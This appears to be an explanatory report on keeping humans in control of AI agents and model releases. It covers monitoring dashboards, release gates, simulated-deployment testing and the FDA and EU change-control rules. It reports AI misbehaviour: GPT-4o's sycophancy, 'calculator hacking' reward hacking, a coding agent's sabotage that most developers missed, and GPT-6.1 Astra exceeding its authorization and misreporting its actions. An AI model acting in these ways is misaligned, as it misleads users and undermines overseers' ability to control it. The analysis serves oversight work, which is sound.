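Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring more directly in *ParallelPilot*. They built a tool for developers who run several agents at once, with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers completed short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at peak, on average, and spent less effort keeping track. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more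 successful at redirecting the agents, though a study this small could have missed a modest improvement.

The dashboard helped people find the agent that needed attention, but they still had to judge its code. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) treats both understanding how a system makes decisions and being able to intervene as conditions of meaningful control. A dashboard that shows an agent as "finished" reveals little about how the agent made its decisions.

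Limited attention can therefore bring the trade-off back. Suppose each agent needs a decision every ten minutes, and checking it properly takes two minutes. One person can supervise five agents if they do nothing else. A better display that halves the checking time would free half their time. But if they use that time to run five more agents, they are fully occupied again, and adding any more would mean less careful checks. Participants in Long and colleagues' study used at least part of their gain to run more agents.

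Clearer warnings may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor showed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Undo lets people watch an agent less closely because they can see the result before deciding whether to keep it. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible is roughly right, undo could cover most of what agents do. But someone still has to notice the mistake, and undo can't recover a secret that the agent has sent to someone else. Autonomy and control are most likely to increase together when the agent's work is reversible, its results are easy to check, and people still give their full attention to the few actions that can't be undone.

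### What careless approvals teach a model

When a vendor trains a model on approvals, an approval given without reading the plan counts as much as a careful one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, the model learns to produce more of them, and users then have even less reason to look closely. They present this as a possibility, not as something anyone has measured in a deployed agent.

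Careless approvals do more harm than random errors in the training data because they all push in the same direction. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands, so such a command would earn 0.86 on average. If a safer method needs a longer explanation and users refuse it 20% of the time, it would earn only 0.80. Training would then favour the dangerous command, a form of reward hacking that exploits users' inattention.

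Inattention also makes each approval weaker evidence that an action was good. In the earlier off-switch example, one approval from a user with a 10% error rate raised the odds that an action was good from 4:1 to 36:1. If the user approves every good action and 86% of bad ones, the odds should rise only to about 4.6:1. An agent that assumes a 10% error rate for this inattentive user will become far too confident.

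Interruptions are ambiguous as well. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, only 32% came from users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 14% from users who had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people are supervising. A vendor could give little weight to approvals from long sessions in which the user missed a planted error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent that asks only about risky actions could collect more meaningful feedback, because people would have a reason to think about each request. That feedback would cover only the actions the risk detector flagged, so the vendor would still need people to check a random sample of the rest.

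## Human control over the release of updates

When a vendor releases a faulty model, the same mistake can occur in thousands of sessions, including those of careful users, whereas a user who approves a dangerous command lets through one mistake. The vendor decides when an update reaches users, so it has a chance to catch faults first. A *release gate* is a test or human decision that an updated model must pass before users receive it.

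### From tests to rollback

A vendor can test an update before release, try it on a small group, widen access in stages, monitor the results, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. Each catches different errors:

| Means of control | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Delay to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Faults for which someone has written a test, and some that expert testers notice | Faults nobody thought to look for | Hours for automated tests, longer for human testers |
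| Small trial group | Faults that change users' reactions within days | Rare faults, slow harms, and faults that users like | 5 to 14 days for GitHub Copilot |
| Gradual rollout | Rarer faults, as the number of users grows | Faults that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts | Two days for the GPT-4o update described below |
| Monitoring | Unexpected faults in real use | Harm that leaves no trace in the logs or complaints | None |
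| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it shortens the exposure | Harm already done | None, though reversing the GPT-4o update took about a day |

The size of a trial limits what it can rule out. If 10,000 people try an update and none has a particular serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and 150,000 of them would have had the problem at that rate.

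A gradual rollout helps only if the vendor can notice a fault before the update reaches everyone. Suppose noticing the fault takes three days. If half of all users get the update on the first day and the rest on the second, the average user will have had the fault for 2.5 days by the end of the third. If only 1% have the update during those three days, the average is 0.03 days. For ChatGPT, 1% would still have been five million people, enough to produce plenty of complaints.

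The vendor can also choose which customers get an update first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The government was concerned about security, and a list of approved customers suits that purpose. The list is less useful for finding out how a model treats ordinary users, because they aren't on it.

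Rollback can't recover a deleted file or reverse a decision that someone made on bad advice. Users' ratings of the faulty version also stay in the vendor's records, and if the vendor trains on them later, the fault may return.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Standard pre-release tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected, often because they are difficult. They show how a model behaves under pressure but not how often it will fail in normal use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate that frequency. The company takes recent conversations with the old model, removes identifying details and the last response, and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then check the new responses for undesirable behaviour.

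OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and it made similar predictions for earlier models in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so when the estimate was 10 cases per 100,000, the true rate was typically around 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. A predicted rise from 10 to 15 is therefore a weak reason to withhold a release, but a predicted rise from 10 to 200 deserves investigation.

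The method would also have revealed a fault that nobody had listed in advance. One model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI calls this form of reward hacking "calculator hacking". Models are also less likely to suspect that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of some conventional tests.

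Agents are harder to simulate because repeating an old session with live tools could delete a file or resend a message. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 to preview GPT-5.5, with another language model imitating the tools' replies. When the imitating model had the original code and records of earlier replies, a second model could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

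OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. At that rate, OpenAI would have to replay about 600,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding one case. A fault that affects one conversation in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million conversations, but with 500 million weekly users it would occur at least 50 times a week. OpenAI therefore still relies on people who try to provoke rare failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

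The simulation also stops after one new response, so it can't show how users will react to the candidate, what they will start asking it to do, or how their ratings will shape the next update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known release failure involved an update that passed most of its tests. The company published two accounts of it within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led the model towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the failure more fully.

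The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several new training signals can together encourage flattery even when each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose the primary signal subtracts one point from a flattering answer and each of four new signals adds 0.3. Flattery still loses 0.7 points with any one of the new signals, but it gains 0.2 with all four, so training starts to encourage it. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its signals, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

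The combined model then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

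OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague human objection, and it released the update:

- On Thursday 24 April it began the rollout, which it completed on Friday.
- Over the next two days it monitored early use. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly.
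- On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Rolling back the update ended users' exposure within days. Monitoring worked this quickly because the fault was easy to notice once hundreds of millions of people had the model. A subtler change in its advice might have lasted much longer.

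### Why the A/B test pointed the wrong way

The new reward came from users' ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests also measured ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to rate agreement highly, training makes the model agree more, and the higher ratings then count as an improvement in the tests.

Suppose users propose a bad plan in 20% of conversations. They approve 40% of the answers that challenge the plan and 80% of those that endorse it. In all other conversations, they approve 75% of answers. The old model challenges 80% of bad plans, and the new model challenges 20%.

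| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans endorsed | 20% | 80% |
| Approval when the plan is bad | 48% | 72% |
| Approval across all conversations | 69.6% | 74.4% |

The new model wins the A/B test by 4.8 percentage points because it gives worse advice. A larger trial wouldn't correct this. With 100,000 rated conversations per version, the 95% interval around that difference is only about 0.4 points either way, so the vendor would be very confident in a misleading result. Meta's count of "Love" reactions was misleading in the same way.

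Such a test can still show that a reward model has misjudged what users like, or that an update is slow or broken. But to detect this fault, the vendor needs a measurement that doesn't depend on approval. In the example, 200 prompts containing bad plans would be more than enough to detect the rise from 20% to 80%, if the graders assessed the advice and not its popularity.

OpenAI's testers provided an independent but imprecise measurement of this kind. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

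Giving testers more influence will delay some good updates. Suppose that 5 in 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty ones and 15% of the rest. They will then object to about 17 of the 100 updates, of which three are faulty. Rejecting all 17 would block nearly five good updates for every bad one. It would be better to hold each of these updates for a few days while someone turns the objection into a test. For example, if a tester complains that the model agrees with everything they say, that is easy to check.

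### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks without human help, because of how it behaved in the company's internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. The newspaper cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose its actions.

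News reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled or postponed the model's release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when a test fails for a trivial reason, but harmful when the user has deliberately withheld permission. A trial that rewarded completed tasks could count the result as a success in both cases. Inaccurate reports from the agent make this worse, because users who rely on its summary would approve work that went beyond their instructions. OpenAI's decision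 therefore drew on the kind of evidence it had lacked, or given too little weight, in April 2025.

The company that bears the commercial cost of the delay also decides whether to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

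A release gate also comes too late for some risks, because a model can cause harm while its developer is training or testing it. The framework therefore requires safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release them. In August 2026, after a security incident during an evaluation, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described slower scaling, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment.

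### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators of medical software have to decide how much a product can change before it needs another review. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The agency's target for the most common type of review is 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the manufacturer. A developer that retrains its model every month can't wait that long to release each version.

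A *predetermined change control plan* moves the review forward. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises it, later changes that follow the plan need no new application. Congress put this arrangement into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

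1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the standards that each new version must meet.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

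Suppose a program examines chest X-rays and moves those with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of a radiologist's queue. Under its authorised plan, the manufacturer may retrain it on images from additional hospitals and listed types of X-ray machine. Each new version must detect more than 90% of collapsed lungs, even at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, and stay within a set limit on false alarms.

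The manufacturer retrains the program and tests it on 400 new images that show a collapsed lung. The program detects 376 of them, or 94%, and the lower end of the interval is about 91%. If this version also meets the limit on false alarms, it is within the plan and the manufacturer can release it. With 94 detections in only 100 images, the lower end would be about 88% and the version would fail, even though the observed rate is the same.

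Now suppose the manufacturer wants the program to remove X-rays it classifies as normal from the queue, so that no radiologist reads them. This change is outside the plan, however accurate the model is. Among 500 patients with a collapsed lung, a program that detects 94% misses 30. At present, those 30 wait longer but a radiologist still sees their images, which would no longer happen under the proposed change. The first update changes what the model has learned and the second gives it more autonomy, so evidence for one doesn't justify the other.

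A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee and test. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o in early 2025 using its existing release tests, the April update might well have passed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act similarly allows some changes to be assessed in advance. Before selling a *high-risk* system, a category that includes many systems used in medicine, hiring, education and policing, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. If a system keeps learning after its release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and it was assessed at the outset and recorded in the technical documentation.

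Retraining the X-ray program within documented limits could therefore go ahead without a new assessment, but using it to remove images from the queue would require one because that would change its intended purpose.

The FDA itself reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes. In the EU, an independent body assesses most medical devices of this kind, but providers of many other high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess their own systems. These providers therefore decide whether their own plans for changes are adequate, although authorities can inspect the documentation and act later.

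Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. The X-ray program could easily create one. If radiologists read unflagged images less carefully, they will miss some of the same collapsed lungs as the program. If their reports then become training labels, the program learns that those images were normal. Its measured accuracy may even rise, because it is being compared with reports that it influenced. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by getting labels from radiologists who haven't seen the program's output, or from later CT scans.

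Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These powers concern individual outputs, so a radiologist who can overrule the program on any image still has no say over which version the hospital receives next month.

Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, subject to formal adoption. General chatbots and coding assistants are mostly not classed as high-risk, so these requirements would not normally apply to an update like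 the one to GPT-4o.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues, who distinguished the three kinds of feedback in the opening section, also propose a document that tracks how a learning system changes. Existing documents for AI models usually describe a model as it was at release. A *Reward Report* describes what the system is optimising, and its authors revise it as the system changes. It covers:

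- the designers' goal and the measurements they use for it
- the reward, the source of the feedback and the known ways it can fail
- who the system affects and how they can object
- how the developer tests the system and what would trigger a review
- a log of changes, with the reasons for them

For the GPT-4o update, the log would have included a new reward based on thumbs ratings. Under known failures, OpenAI would have had to describe what those ratings might encourage, and it had already discussed the risk of sycophancy. A reviewer could then have asked which test would detect sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that its ordinary release notes didn't include enough information about the changes, and that it didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

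A report can't block a release by itself, so it is most useful to someone with the authority to delay an update. It will also omit any risk the developer overlooks. Writing reports by hand takes effort, which limits how often people can revise them. A company could have software record the data and test results for every version, and require a person to write an entry whenever the reward changes. Under that rule, someone at Cursor would have had to write an entry when the company corrected Composer's reward.

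### Frequent small updates and rare large ones

Small updates help a vendor because each differs little from the version before. If something goes wrong, there are fewer possible causes, and reverting loses little progress. Composer's five-hour cycle also keeps its training data fresh. People have weeks to review a large update, but it may combine many changes, as the GPT-4o update did, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a fault.

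These advantages shrink when a fault takes time to notice. If a vendor releases a version every five hours and a fault takes two days to appear in complaints, about ten versions will carry it by then. Engineers can find the version that introduced it by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, which takes at most four tests. But the later versions may have learned from reactions to the faulty one, so the vendor may have to discard all ten.

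Small declines are also hard to detect. The earlier A/B test needed about 1,500 requests per version to detect a change of five percentage points, but detecting a fall of half a point takes about 150,000 requests per version. Ten successive falls of half a point can therefore pass a gate that would have stopped a single fall of five points. If a system is updated every five hours, and each update lowers the acceptance rate by 0.1 points, the 144 updates in 30 days would lower it by about 14 points.

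A vendor can prevent this by comparing each candidate with a fixed version that people have reviewed thoroughly, as well as with its immediate predecessor. It can keep serving the reviewed version to a small share of users, who will miss some improvements. A KL penalty measured from that version rather than a moving anchor would also limit the total change. To catch faults that users like, the comparison needs a measure other than approval, because the acceptance rate could rise with every update while the advice gets worse.

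Automated tests can check every version, while people review the accumulated change at longer intervals. Some updates should go to human reviewers immediately, including any that change the reward, add a tool or let the system act with less approval. Users may also need to reconsider the authority they gave the earlier version. A vendor's guess about how much users will notice is a poor basis for skipping human review, as the supposedly subtle update to GPT-4o showed.
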